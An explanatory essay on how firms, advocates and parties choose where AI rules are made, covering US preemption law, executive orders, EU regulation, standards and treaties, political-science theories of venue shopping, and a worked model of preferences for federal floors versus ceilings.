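# Choosing where AI rules are made: how firms, advocates and parties pick the level and venue by expected result

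## Who can make rules for AI and whose rule prevails

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) can come from state legislatures, national governments, the European Union (EU), courts, technical standards bodies and international organisations. Firms, advocacy groups and political parties often back whichever of these they expect to make the rule they want, and some switch to another when their expectations change.

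In March 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House asking it to shield firms that joined a voluntary federal programme from state rules on the security of the most advanced AI models. In September 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four California AI bills and urged states to keep legislating until Congress acts. Lehane attributed OpenAI's change of mind on some of the bills to a recent jump in what AI models can do. That month Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that political funds with backing from OpenAI's president were spending heavily on a national framework that would override state rules.

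A venue is any body that can make, apply or block a rule. Its level may be local, state, national, European or international. The choice of venue matters largely because a rule from one venue can override a rule from another.

### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a state law that collides with it gives way. Lawyers call this preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for lawmakers, covers three main kinds:

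- Express preemption: Congress writes the displacement into the statute. Federal pesticide law, for instance, bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.
- Conflict preemption: nobody can obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Supreme Court's illustration is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8%.
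- Field preemption: federal regulation fills a subject so completely, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that the states have no room left. Arizona could not make it a state crime to break the federal rule that foreign nationals carry registration papers, even though the state was only backing up federal law.

An express preemption clause can block state laws without setting a federal rule to replace them. In 2025 a budget bill in Congress contained a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI. Hung (2026) points out in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the clause gave no agency the job of regulating AI in the states' place. The Senate removed the clause by a vote of 99 to 1.

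Conflict preemption is harder to predict because it depends heavily on how a court interprets Congress's purpose. Two car safety cases reached opposite results on similar questions. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, and the Supreme Court held that this blocked a state-law claim that Honda should have fitted a driver's airbag. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), federal rules let carmakers choose between two kinds of rear seatbelt, and the Court allowed a state-law claim over the choice. The Congressional Research Service explains that the cases differed because regulators had cared about preserving the choice of restraints but not much about the choice of belts. The Court has inconsistently applied a presumption against preemption in areas that states have traditionally governed.

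Courts are reluctant to find that Congress has taken over a whole field of regulation. Congress has done so for nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court still upheld California's restrictions on new nuclear plants in 1983 because the state's concern was economic. The Court has since narrowed the cases in which it will examine a state's motives. At the end of 2025 there was little federal AI regulation for state laws to conflict with, so Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, doubted that many of the disputed state laws were vulnerable to existing federal rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Preemption Choice*, which summarises a book of that name by a group of law professors, describes Congress and federal agencies as historically sharing power with the states in most cases, but recently becoming more aggressive in displacing them.

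A court can also strike down a state law even when no federal statute applies. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and judges read this as an implied limit on the states, known as the dormant commerce clause. In September 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also backs the funds campaigning for a national framework, argued that some state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. Bullock thinks the argument is weak. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court's majority said that state laws challenged on this ground generally stand unless they deliberately favour in-state businesses over out-of-state ones, and even people who make the argument typically concede that the state AI laws they dislike do not discriminate this way.

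### Floors and ceilings

Most preemption fights are about how much room a federal rule leaves above it. Suppose Congress passed this (invented) rule:

> A developer must have an outside assessor test each frontier model for at least 100 hours before release.

Congress could make a federal testing requirement a floor by adding "A state may require more testing," or a ceiling by adding "No state may require testing in addition to or different from this."

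Suppose California wants 300 hours. If the federal 100 hours is a floor, a developer that sells in California must do 300, and the rest of the country benefits because it gets the same model. If the 100 hours is a ceiling, federal law overrides California's, and 100 hours is the most anyone can demand. A state that wants only 50 hours changes nothing in either case. A firm that expects strict states will therefore care at least as much about the sentence that makes the number a floor or a ceiling as about the number itself.

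If Congress added neither sentence, the courts would have to decide whether California's rule stands. A developer can obey both laws by testing for 300 hours, so the kind of conflict at issue in the avocado case does not arise. The argument would be over whether Congress chose 100 hours as a minimum for safety or as a balance between safety and releasing models quickly. If it was a balance, California's rule starts to look like the claim in the airbag case.

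Federal statutes include both floors and ceilings. Hazardous waste law sets a floor by leaving states free to impose "more stringent" requirements than the federal ones, while the pesticide labelling clause sets a ceiling. Drafters usually create a floor with a savings clause, which Duke University (2022) defines as a provision that limits a statute's preemptive effect by marking off categories of state law that it leaves alone. Under the savings clause in the *Geier* statute, meeting the federal standard did not exempt anyone from common law liability. Because of this clause, the Court found that Congress had not expressly displaced the airbag claim, but the claim still lost because the Court found an implied conflict.

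### What presidents and agencies can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can announce a policy and direct officials to sue states or look for grants to withhold from them, but it is not a statute, and only federal law displaces state law. When President Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws in December 2025, Bullock wrote that it did not, and could not, preempt any of them. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Constitution grants the president no such power and Congress has not delegated it. People with very different interests agree on this. WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* quotes a post in which Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same point and added that Congress could in theory preempt state laws. OpenAI had conceded nine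 months earlier, in a footnote to Lehane's 2025 letter, that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress".

A federal agency can preempt state law by issuing a regulation, but a policy statement is generally not enough. The agency also generally needs authority from Congress, express or implied, to regulate the subject and to override inconsistent state law.

The two agencies that Trump's order turned to probably lack the authority to preempt state law. The Federal Communications Commission regulates telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, called an attempt to stretch the commission's statute that far "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices, and Bullock found no instance of it using that power to preempt a state's civil rights or consumer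 protection law. Legal experts quoted in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) had similar doubts about both agencies. Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's broad reading of an old statute.

In November 2026 the privacy group EPIC still argued that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents acting alone, but an agency could override state laws if Congress gave it the power.

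### European rules, standards and international codes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it binds every member state directly, without national parliaments having to pass it first. A directive, the EU's other main kind of law, sets a result and leaves each country to write its own law to achieve it. EU law takes precedence over national law, and national courts must set aside a national law that conflicts with it. Member states may not add their own restrictions on developing, selling or using the AI systems the Act covers unless the Act allows them to. For example, it lets them keep or pass laws that give workers more protection when their employers use AI. National authorities enforce much of EU law, and in data protection a single one of them, the lead authority, handles a firm's cross-border cases.

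A technical standard has no legal force of its own. Experts, many of them from companies, agree on a way to test or document something, a standards body publishes it, and anyone may ignore it. Hung notes that a standard has no effect if nobody adopts it. A legislature can give a standard legal force by ordering firms to comply. AB 1864, one of the four California bills that OpenAI endorsed, would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal standards for screening. The EU more often offers firms an incentive. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write a harmonised standard. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the law. A firm may comply some other way, but it must then show that it meets those requirements. Most firms will presumably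 follow the standard, which gives the people who draft it considerable influence over what the law requires in practice.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it and normally reaches firms only through national law. In the United States, many treaties have no effect in court until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, requires governments to address risks from private companies' AI but lets each one choose how.

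A soft code, a set of commitments that firms or governments adopt voluntarily, is legally binding only if a law refers to it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is an example. Signing is optional, but a firm that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor asking the state to avoid duplicating such regimes. The version of the letter on OpenAI's website asks California to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they have signed the EU code or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have given the voluntary European code legal effect in California.

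Countries and companies may also follow a code if their access to technology depends on it. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, quotes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a US-led forum that would make AI available to the countries and companies that follow its rules. No court would enforce those rules, but a country that needed the models would have a strong reason to follow them.

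### The venues compared

Legal rank is a poor guide to a rule's practical reach. A state's law covers business in that state, but a developer with one model for the whole country may find it simplest to follow the strictest large state's law everywhere. States that copy one another's laws can also come close to creating a national rule without an act of Congress. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism" and cites the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the example, but still prefers a federal framework.

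OpenAI's dealings with California rest on the same assumption. The company had opposed SB 53, the state's 2025 safety law for frontier developers, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stated aim was to raise the bar "across the industry", which only makes sense if a California statute reaches well beyond California.

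| Venue | Who decides | Who gets in | How far the rule reaches | How hard it is to undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State legislature | Elected legislators and the governor | Anyone who can lobby or testify; local groups have a real chance | Business in the state; often further in practice | Moderate: a new state law, an act of Congress or a court ruling can end it |
| US Congress | House, Senate and president | Lobbyists, donors, expert witnesses, organised voters | The whole country; can displace state law | Hard: takes another act of Congress |
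| Federal agency | Appointed officials, within powers from Congress | Anyone may comment on most proposed rules; firms with lawyers do so most | The whole country, within the agency's subject | Moderate: a new rulemaking, a court or Congress |
| President, by executive order | The president | Advisers and people with access to them | Federal officials; states and firms only through powers that Congress has granted | Easy: the next president can revoke it |
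| Federal courts | Judges | Parties with a concrete injury; others can file supporting briefs | The parties, and later cases through precedent | Hard for constitutional rulings; Congress can rewrite a statute after other rulings |
| European Union | Parliament and member governments, on a Commission proposal | Member governments, trade associations, firms and advocacy groups | All member states, and foreign firms that sell there | Hard: takes a new proposal and both lawmaking bodies |
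| Standards body | Technical committees, usually by consensus | Whoever can pay for experts' time over several years | Firms that adopt the standard; further if a law refers to it | Easy on paper through revision; harder once a law relies on it |
| Treaty body | Governments that negotiate and ratify | Diplomats; firms and advocacy groups mostly as observers | States that ratify; firms through national law | Hard to amend; a single state can usually withdraw |
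| Soft international code | The governments, organisations or firms that draft it | Mostly those whom the drafters invite | Those who sign up, unless a law gives it effect | Easy: a signatory can walk away |

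## What makes a choice of venue outcome-driven

A choice of venue is outcome-driven when an actor backs a venue because of the rule it expects to get there, and would back another if its expectations reversed. Actors can often guess which venue is most likely to make the rule they want, because venues differ in who gets a hearing and how far their rules reach. The alternative is to back a venue because it is fit to decide, for example because it has the expertise or answers to the people the rule affects.

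The outcome an actor wants may be that no rule is made. A glossary entry called *Venues* describes coalitions trying to move decisions to places where they think they can win, avoid losing or slow things down. A firm that wants no AI law is therefore making an outcome-driven choice if it prefers a legislature because it expects deadlock there.

When people trust a venue because it tends to make good rules, it is hard to separate their belief that it is the right venue from their preference for the results they expect. The difference shows when Congress, for example, passes an AI bill they dislike. Those who think Congress is the right body to regulate AI will still think so, while those who backed it to get a particular bill will start to look for another venue. Most actors probably have some of each motive.

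*Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (Pralle 2003) defines venue shopping as finding the decision setting "that offers the best prospects for reaching one's policy goals". This differs slightly from outcome-driven choice, because an actor that already wins in its current venue has no need to search, but its decision to stay can be just as outcome-driven.

### Where the idea comes from

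The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the basic argument in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his 1957 address to the American Political Science Association. If Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry joins in, the fight changes no matter what Harry does. Schattschneider concluded that political strategy is largely about whom to bring into a conflict and whom to keep out. Someone who can keep a conflict narrow enough knows the balance of forces, and so the result, in advance. The losers in a private conflict want to widen it, so they appeal to public authority for help.

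Arguments about the right level of government are part of this contest. Schattschneider listed localism, privacy and free enterprise among the ideas that keep conflicts small, and equality and equal protection of the laws among those that enlarge them. "Leave it to the states" may be a sincere principle, but it also affects who takes part. The effect is not always the same. Opponents of public housing sought local referendums on housing projects, which Schattschneider described as an attempt to manipulate how visible the policy was.

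Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built this into a theory of policy change in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Cairney's textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) lays out the steps. A small circle of officials and interest groups controls the institution that decides an issue and the accepted view of the problem. The circle keeps outsiders away by presenting the issue as technical or dull. Those it shuts out can appeal to the wider public or look for another institution that sees the problem differently. If one takes up the issue, more people get involved, the accepted view shifts further and still more institutions take an interest.

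Baumgartner and Jones found that American environmental groups that kept losing regulatory decisions in one part of the federal government went to members of Congress who had not been involved before. In 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which gave the groups better access to another venue, the courts. Critics of nuclear power similarly used public licensing hearings to raise safety concerns, and by the 1970s press coverage had turned against the industry.

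Cairney writes that Baumgartner and Jones also held that there is usually no "iron clad logic" for assigning an issue to the national or local level, and that responsibility for an issue often moves over time. If they are right, an actor can usually find a respectable argument for whichever level suits it.

They also say that the search for a venue is often trial and error. Pralle's study of Canadian forest campaigners who took their cause abroad supports this and adds other motives. Advocacy groups sometimes pick a venue because it suits their organisation's needs and identity, or because they have come to understand the problem differently. A group that now sees logging as an international problem has a reason to go abroad even if it does not expect to win there.

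### Neighbouring ideas

A litigant's choice of court, or forum shopping, is usually outcome-driven, and few people expect lawyers to choose otherwise. It differs from choosing where AI rules are made because a plaintiff has to file somewhere, jurisdiction rules limit the options, and the court applies existing law to one dispute. The distinction is less clear when an organisation brings a test case to strike down a state AI law for everyone, because the court is then deciding what the rule will be.

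Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to where the rules are lighter, as when a developer trains its models in another country to avoid a domestic testing requirement. The requirement itself stays the same. If the developer instead asks Congress to override the requirement, it is trying to change which body makes the rule. Firms can combine the two by threatening to leave unless the rule changes.

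Regime shifting, which means moving an issue from one international body to another to change the rules, is a special case of outcome-driven choice. Governments do most of it because they are the members of those bodies. The term does not cover a firm that supports having Congress rather than California set AI rules.

The hardest neighbour to tell apart is the functional argument that a level fits the problem. People who make this argument usually appeal to one of these considerations:

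- Spillovers: if an unsafe model released in one state can do harm in all of them, the state that regulates it bears the cost of a benefit that goes mostly to others.
- Scale: one well-staffed national testing body may do better work than fifty small ones.
- Local differences: communities may reasonably disagree about AI in schools or policing, and local rules let each have what it prefers.

None of these depends on whether the resulting rule is strict or lenient. Someone who sincerely holds a functional view should accept a level's decisions even when they disagree with them, and should want different levels for different problems.

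### Why a single statement proves little

Someone worried about conflicting state laws would say that AI needs one national rule, but so would someone who expects Congress to be lenient. OpenAI's turn towards California's bills is just as ambiguous. The company may have changed its mind because models became more capable, as it said, or it may have given up on Congress passing the national rule it preferred, and the public record fits both accounts.

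Asking actors to be honest would not solve this, because they may not know their own motives. Posner and Sunstein (2016), in *Institutional Flip-Flops*, examine people who defend a view about the filibuster, federalism or the courts with great conviction and drop it as soon as it hurts their side. They attribute much of this to "merits bias", a kind of motivated reasoning in which a person's short-term political commitments make the answer to a difficult institutional question seem obvious.

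Asking people for their reasons also doesn't help much in telling whether a choice of venue is outcome-driven. In *Politics as Rational Deliberation or Theater*, a reply to Posner and Sunstein, Tushnet (2016) points out that people can nearly always find a socially acceptable distinction between two similar cases. Republicans objected when Democrats used reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster, to pass health care legislation in 2010. Republicans had used it fourteen times since 1981, but they could answer that nobody had used it before to pass a major social programme with only one party's votes. Tushnet thinks an answer like this meets the low standard that Posner and Sunstein set.

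### A test in three parts

A better approach is to watch what an actor does when its circumstances change:

1. Does it keep to the same level when control of that level changes hands?
2. Does it keep to the same level when the issue changes?
3. Does it keep to the same level when the proposed rule changes from a floor to a ceiling?

A change in party control of Congress gives the clearest evidence of whether a choice of venue is outcome-driven. An election changes what Congress is likely to do about AI, but not how far a model's effects spread or how much a testing laboratory costs. A firm that wanted a national rule for functional reasons like these before the election should still want one afterwards.

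However, the observer has to follow the same actor through the change. Tushnet objects that much of the evidence on flip-flopping treats a party as a single actor when it is a "they". Lisa Murkowski, one of the Republican senators who objected in the health care fight, was 24 in 1981, too young to be a senator. Tushnet also lists 34 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus of 2013 and 2014 who had not been senators in 2005 and 2006, so the party's position on the filibuster might have changed without any individual Democrat changing theirs. Companies are easier to follow because a company has a continuing interest and usually speaks through one policy office, but a new chief executive can still bring sincerely different views.

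Comparing an actor's positions on different issues can reveal what the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called "fair-weather federalism" in a 2017 commentary, meaning respect for the limits on federal power only when it is convenient. The commentary mainly criticised the first Trump administration, which belonged to the party of state autonomy but was pressing cities to help enforce immigration law. It also criticised Democrats for relying on constitutional limits they had denounced when those limits stood in the way of progressive policies.

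This part of the test can easily produce false alarms, because a functional view should lead to different levels for different problems. Someone may want national rules for frontier models and local rules for AI in classrooms without being inconsistent. A fair comparison is between issues with similar spillovers, economies of scale and local differences. If a firm says fifty state laws on AI safety are unworkable but accepts fifty state laws on an equally mobile product, it needs to explain why it treats the two differently.

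What the change from floor to ceiling shows depends on the reason the actor gives. In the invented example used earlier, a federal rule requires 100 hours of outside testing. A person whose stated aim is to protect everyone in the country should welcome the rule as a floor, and has no obvious reason to stop California from requiring 300. A person whose stated aim is uniformity can reject the floor in good faith, but should also accept a ceiling of 300 hours. If they support uniformity at 100 hours but argue for state authority when Congress proposes 300, they probably cared about the number of hours.

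Failing one part of the test does not prove that a choice was outcome-driven, because the actor may have learned something. Tushnet suggests that senators who changed their minds about the filibuster were working out, untidily, what rules suited a newly hyperpartisan Senate. Posner and Sunstein also allow for learning, and add that a group's position may shift because its members compromised. One way to check a claim of learning is to see whether the actor applies the new view even where it hurts the actor's own interests. Passing the test also means little if none of the changes would have hurt those interests.

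### Some hard cases

If a firm backs a state AI law and later backs a national law modelled on it, it has changed its preferred level of government but not the rule it supports. This looks like a fairly harmless kind of outcome-driven choice. Much depends on whether the national law is a floor or a ceiling, because a firm may want a ceiling mainly to stop the original state from tightening its law later. Carmakers came to support national emissions rules in the 1960s, after states had begun to write their own. A firm deserves credit if it said at the start that the state law was a stopgap, because it committed itself before it knew what Congress would offer. OpenAI deserves some credit here for being open about its preference for a federal framework.

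An advocate may say that AI is a national problem but go to the states because Congress is blocked. Expected results clearly influence this choice, but the advocate's view of who *should* decide may still be a matter of principle. The way to find out is to see what the advocate does when Congress moves. Suppose Congress comes close to passing a national law that is weaker than the best state laws and overrides them. The advocate can oppose the bill as too weak and still hold the original view, as long as they want Congress to write a better one. But if they start arguing that AI regulation naturally belongs to the states, the timing gives reason to suspect that the expected result changed their view.

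Some actors never have to choose between principle and interest. The Cato commentary passes the control test well, since it held a Republican administration to limits that Republicans claim to support. But its examples were federal pressure on cities over immigration, federal help for police who seize property from people never convicted of a crime, and an expected federal crackdown on marijuana. A libertarian would dislike all of these whichever level of government was responsible. A federal law that stops states from regulating business would be a harder test of a libertarian's federalism. Likewise, a developer that sells one model nationwide gains from uniform rules in most circumstances, so its support for them is weak evidence of principle until somebody proposes a uniform rule that it would hate.

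Until such a case arises, nobody can tell what the actor's motive is. Often this does not matter much, because a self-interested actor can still make a good argument. If fifty testing regimes would waste safety researchers' time, that is true no matter who points it out. Motive matters more for predicting what the actor will do next, or for deciding how far to trust its promise to accept a strict national rule later.

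### Whether it is wrong

Many political scientists would see nothing scandalous in this. Schattschneider thought that people are as likely to quarrel about political means as about ends, because their views on how to organise politics go with what they want to achieve. No institution is neutral between all the sides in a conflict, so a campaigner who insists on the existing venue also favours someone. OpenStax's *Competitive Federalism Today*, a textbook account, treats it as routine for American interest groups to take an issue to the federal government or the states, whichever they think gives them an advantage, as with abortion, gun control and the drinking age. Posner, in a short post also called *Institutional flip-flops*, adds that many of the accusations are posturing too, and that some people who switch are trying to settle an unclear institutional norm in their own favour.

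There is also a positive case for choosing a venue by its expected result. Without a second venue, the environmental groups of the 1960s would have kept losing to officials who had already made up their minds. After Trump's first election, the legal scholars Heather Gerken and Joshua Revesz similarly told progressives that states and cities offered a way to "resist Washington overreach" and force Republicans to compromise.

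The main objection is that using many venues costs money. A large AI company can afford lobbyists in dozens of state capitals, lawyers in several courts and engineers on standards committees for years, while a parents' group may manage one hearing. Schattschneider's best-known complaint about interest-group politics, from a 1960 book quoted in Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, was that "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". If each new venue gives the losing side another chance, the side with more money can use more of those chances.

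In *Federalism is unlikely to save progressive politics*, Miller disputes Gerken and Revesz's optimism about the states. Miller's earlier *The Representational Biases of Federalism* (2007) questioned the usual reading of Schattschneider, on which local conflicts shut people out and national ones let them in. Miller argued that it is an empirical question which venues are open to which interests. This seems right, and it also applies to the objection about money. Extra venues probably help outsiders most when one closed group controls the default venue, as it once did in nuclear power, and help wealthy incumbents most when an outsider has just won in one venue and has to defend the win in all the others.

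Another objection is that opportunism about levels of government leaves both parties worse off. The Cato commentary warned conservatives that if a president could attach new conditions to federal grants to punish sanctuary cities, a later Democratic president could do the same to force gun control on the states. It argued that if both sides accepted firm limits on federal power, each would have less to fear from losing a national election. But if only one party keeps to such limits, it gives up policies it wants and gets no protection in return.

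## How expected results change an actor's preferred level

A firm that opposes every national AI bill can start lobbying for one just because it becomes more worried about what the states will do, even if its opinion of each rule stays the same. An advocacy group can likewise go from supporting a national bill to opposing all of them when its expectations about the states change.

### A worked example

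A developer sells one AI model across the United States. With no rule, its yearly burden is 0. A weak national rule would raise that burden to 20. A strict state rule would raise it to 75, with 60 from the rule itself and 15 from handling differences between states' rules. An advocacy group values the weak rule at 20 and the strict one at 60, and gains nothing from the developer's extra 15.

Let p be the chance that the states adopt the strict rule if Congress leaves them free to. Congress can do nothing, pass the weak rule as a ceiling, or pass it as a floor. Under a ceiling, the firm pays 20 whatever the states want. Under a floor, it pays 75 if the states adopt the strict rule and 20 if they don't.

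| | Formula | p = 10% | p = 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm's cost, no national rule | 75p | 7.5 | 45 |
| Firm's cost, weak ceiling | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Firm's cost, weak floor | 20 + 55p | 25.5 | 53 |
| Group's benefit, no national rule | 60p | 6 | 36 |
| Group's benefit, weak ceiling | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Group's benefit, weak floor | 20 + 40p | 24 | 44 |

At 10%, the firm expects to pay only 7.5 if Congress does nothing, so it opposes both a national ceiling and a national floor. At 60%, it expects to pay 45 if Congress does nothing. It then supports a ceiling, which would lower its expected cost to 20, but still opposes a floor, which would raise it to 53.

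At 10%, the group prefers a floor but would also welcome a ceiling, which is worth 20 to it, compared with 6 for inaction. At 60%, inaction is worth 36, so a ceiling would be a loss, and a floor, worth 44, is the best option. The firm and the group have both changed sides on the ceiling, although the firm dislikes each rule as much as before and the group likes each rule as much as before.

The firm starts to prefer a weak ceiling to nothing when 75p passes 20, at about 27%, and the group stops preferring it when 60p passes 20, at about 33%. Between those points, both prefer the weak ceiling. They agree only because differing state rules cost the firm 15 without benefiting the group. Without that cost, they would switch at the same point, and there would be no range in which both preferred the ceiling.

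The group always ranks the floor first, and the firm always ranks it last. This fits ChangeLab Solutions' *Preemption*, which describes most environmental and public health advocates as favouring floors and opposing ceilings.

The example rests on several assumptions:

- Lobbying is free, and Congress will pass the weak rule if asked.
- A strict state rule affects the firm's whole national business.
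- Only one year counts.
- Nobody will change the national rule later.
- Everyone knows p, a floor does not alter it, and nobody minds risk.
- A ceiling comes with a rule attached.

The last of these is usually realistic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that when Congress has preempted state laws, it has typically replaced them with a substantive federal rule. It also reads Supreme Court precedent as requiring Congress to regulate private conduct if it bars states from a field, which would have left the 2025 moratorium open to challenge. A ceiling without a federal rule would cost the firm nothing, so the firm would want it at any p above zero.

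### Relaxing the assumptions

**Cost of access.** If a campaign for the ceiling costs the firm 10, it is worth running only when 75p exceeds 30, so the firm waits until p exceeds 40%. The group has a limited budget. At 10%, winning a national ceiling would gain it 14, but if the same money spent in state capitals could raise p to 60%, it would gain 30. The group may therefore go to the states even if it thinks AI is a national problem.

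The reach of a rule can change which side wants a ceiling. Suppose the strict states account for a fifth of the firm's sales and it can sell a separate version there. The strict rule now costs the firm 12 plus the 15 for differing rules, or 27. At a 60% probability, it expects to pay 16.2 and no longer wants a ceiling. The group's expected benefit from the states falls to 7.2, so the group would now welcome one.

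Many state rules reach much further than this. California's carbon standards for fuel also bind out-of-state producers that sell there, and Democracy Journal's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* describes them as effectively setting the national standard.

**Durability.** Suppose p is 10% this year and 60% next year, and Congress will consider the ceiling only now. Inaction would cost the firm 52.5 over the two years and the ceiling 40, so the firm backs the ceiling before the state threat has arrived. For the group, inaction is worth 42 and the ceiling 40, so it narrowly opposes a bill that it would have welcomed on this year's figures alone. (A sunset after the first year would undo both switches.)

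**Veto points.** A firm that wants a ceiling must get a bill through every stage, while one that is happy with the status quo needs it to fail at only one. At 60% the ceiling would save the firm 25. If the bill has a one in five chance of passing, the expected saving is 5, which doesn't justify a campaign that costs 10. The firm would then keep fighting in state capitals even though it prefers a national rule. Before the 2026 midterm elections, LawAI, a legal research institute, thought a push for federal preemption would most likely produce nothing because of the Senate filibuster and growing polarisation.

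A national venue may not stay lenient, because a new Congress can change the rule. Let s be the chance that the next Congress replaces the weak ceiling with a strict one that costs the firm 60 and is worth 60 to the group. The national rule's expected cost to the firm and its expected value to the group are then both 20 + 40s. With p at 60%, the firm prefers to have Congress decide if s is below 62.5%, and the group does if s is above 40%. At s = 50%, both want Congress to decide. If an election raises s to 70%, the firm should go back to supporting the states, even though nothing has changed there.

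An advocate who is unsure who will govern also has a reason to keep state laws in force as a backup. If a later administration stops enforcing the national rule, state laws still apply under a floor, whereas a ceiling would leave no enforced rule. States do hedge in this way. *Climate Policy Havens* (Farber 2025) recounts that after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, states that favoured climate action prepared to protect their own policies, and California's governor called a special session of the legislature to plan its opposition to Trump.

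### State law as a threat

So far, Congress has had only one rule to offer. If it can choose how strict to make a ceiling, the chance of state action affects which ceilings both sides would accept. Suppose each point of burden on the firm is worth one point to the group, as it is for the 20 and the 60. If the chance of strict state laws is 10%, both sides prefer a ceiling to inaction only if its strength is between 6 and 7.5. At 60%, the range is 36 to 45. A credible prospect of strict state laws therefore raises the strength of the national rule both sides would accept about sixfold, even if the states never pass those laws.

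Hills (2007) argues in *Against Preemption* that members of Congress tend to avoid divisive issues and concentrate on services to constituents. State politicians can disrupt this by regulating businesses, which then ask Congress to preempt the state laws and so put the issue on its agenda. Business groups have a steadier incentive to seek preemption than their opponents have to resist it. Hills concludes that courts should be slow to infer preemption, because businesses will then have to ask for it openly, and the public debate will be livelier.

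State laws can also lead advocates to seek federal rules. DeShazo's *Timing and form of federal regulation* found that in climate policy in the 2000s, state measures led industry to seek uniform preemptive rules but left environmentalists dissatisfied enough to want federal action as well. The article calls this convergence "hitting the regulatory sweet spot", and calls industry's part in it "defensive preemption", meaning the pursuit of a national rule to displace or forestall stricter state ones. It also expected US climate legislation to include a cap-and-trade scheme soon. The House passed one in 2009 but it died in the Senate, so demand from both sides is not enough to produce a national law when there are many veto points.

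A threat can also backfire. Suppose the group raises p from 10% to 60%, and the firm responds by getting the weak ceiling through Congress over the group's objections. The group's expected result falls from 36 to 20, which is still better than the 6 it started with. But if the firm gets a ceiling with no federal rule attached, the group ends up with 0 and would have done better not to raise p. For advocates, the content of the federal rule may matter more than whether preemption happens.

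States can still put some pressure on Congress after it preempts their laws. LeClercq (2025) describes a growing number of state bills that conflict with federal law but take effect only if other states pass the same bill and Congress amends that federal law. Passing such a bill doesn't violate federal law in the meantime, and it shows Congress how much support a change would have.

### What the formal models predict

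Political scientists and economists have built more general models of these choices. Their models reach different conclusions, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about who gains from a strict rule elsewhere and where lobbies are strong.

Gordon and Landa, in *National Conflict in a Federal System*, model states that want different amounts of regulation. Congress sets a floor F. A state whose preferred level α is above F can "top up" to α, but a state that prefers less than F cannot "top down", so each state ends up with the larger of F and α. Each state also benefits from strict policy in the others, as it would from cleaner air upwind.

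Low-demand states therefore have more reason to fight a high floor than high-demand states have to fight a low one. Without spillovers, a state that wanted strict policy would have no reason to fight for a higher floor, since it could pass its own law. Low-demand states also want less from Congress than they would if states could not go above the floor, because they already get some of the benefit of their neighbours' strict laws. As a result, polarisation over national policy can be greater in a federal system than in a unitary one, even if people's preferences are the same in both. Leaving more to the states may not calm national politics, as is commonly hoped.

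Spillovers can also make a state want a national floor above its own preferred level. *Fail-Safe Federalism* (Gordon and Landa 2015, preliminary draft) includes a regulatory model in which a state's ideal floor is α/(1 − αβ), where β measures how much harm from other states matters to it. If α and β are both one half, a state that would remove half of a harm by its own law wants a floor that removes two thirds. In the draft's two-period model of public spending, both sides take more extreme positions now if tastes may change and Congress may be too gridlocked to change policy in response. States that want less spending move further, because they would be the ones stuck with a national policy they could not reduce.

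Gordon and Landa's main model differs most from the worked example on ceilings. In the model, every state prefers a given national policy with topping up allowed to the same policy without it, so even low-demand states should not want a ceiling. The firm in the example wants one because it pays for the topping up. Gordon and Landa recognise that one state's topping up can harm other states instead of benefiting them, and mention that strict Californian car standards might raise car prices nationwide. A state should therefore accept California's demand for more AI testing if it gets safer models as a result, but it has reason to side with the firms if it mainly notices higher prices.

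Their model has no lobbies. Moore and Giovinazzo (2011) add one in *The Distortion Gap* and assume it is equally powerful at both levels, so if it controls a state's legislature, it also controls that state's votes in Congress. Suppose voters in 90% of states want policy A, and a lobby for policy B controls 40% of those states and 40% of the rest. If each state decides for itself, 64% of states get the policy their voters want. If Congress decides, A wins 54% to 46%, so 90% of states do.

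In the same example, the lobby does better if the states decide separately, because it gets its way in 46% of them, and nowhere if Congress decides. But if it controls 45% of states instead of 40%, B has a narrow majority in Congress and becomes law everywhere. This small gain in strength makes Congress the lobby's best level, even though what the states threaten to do hasn't changed.

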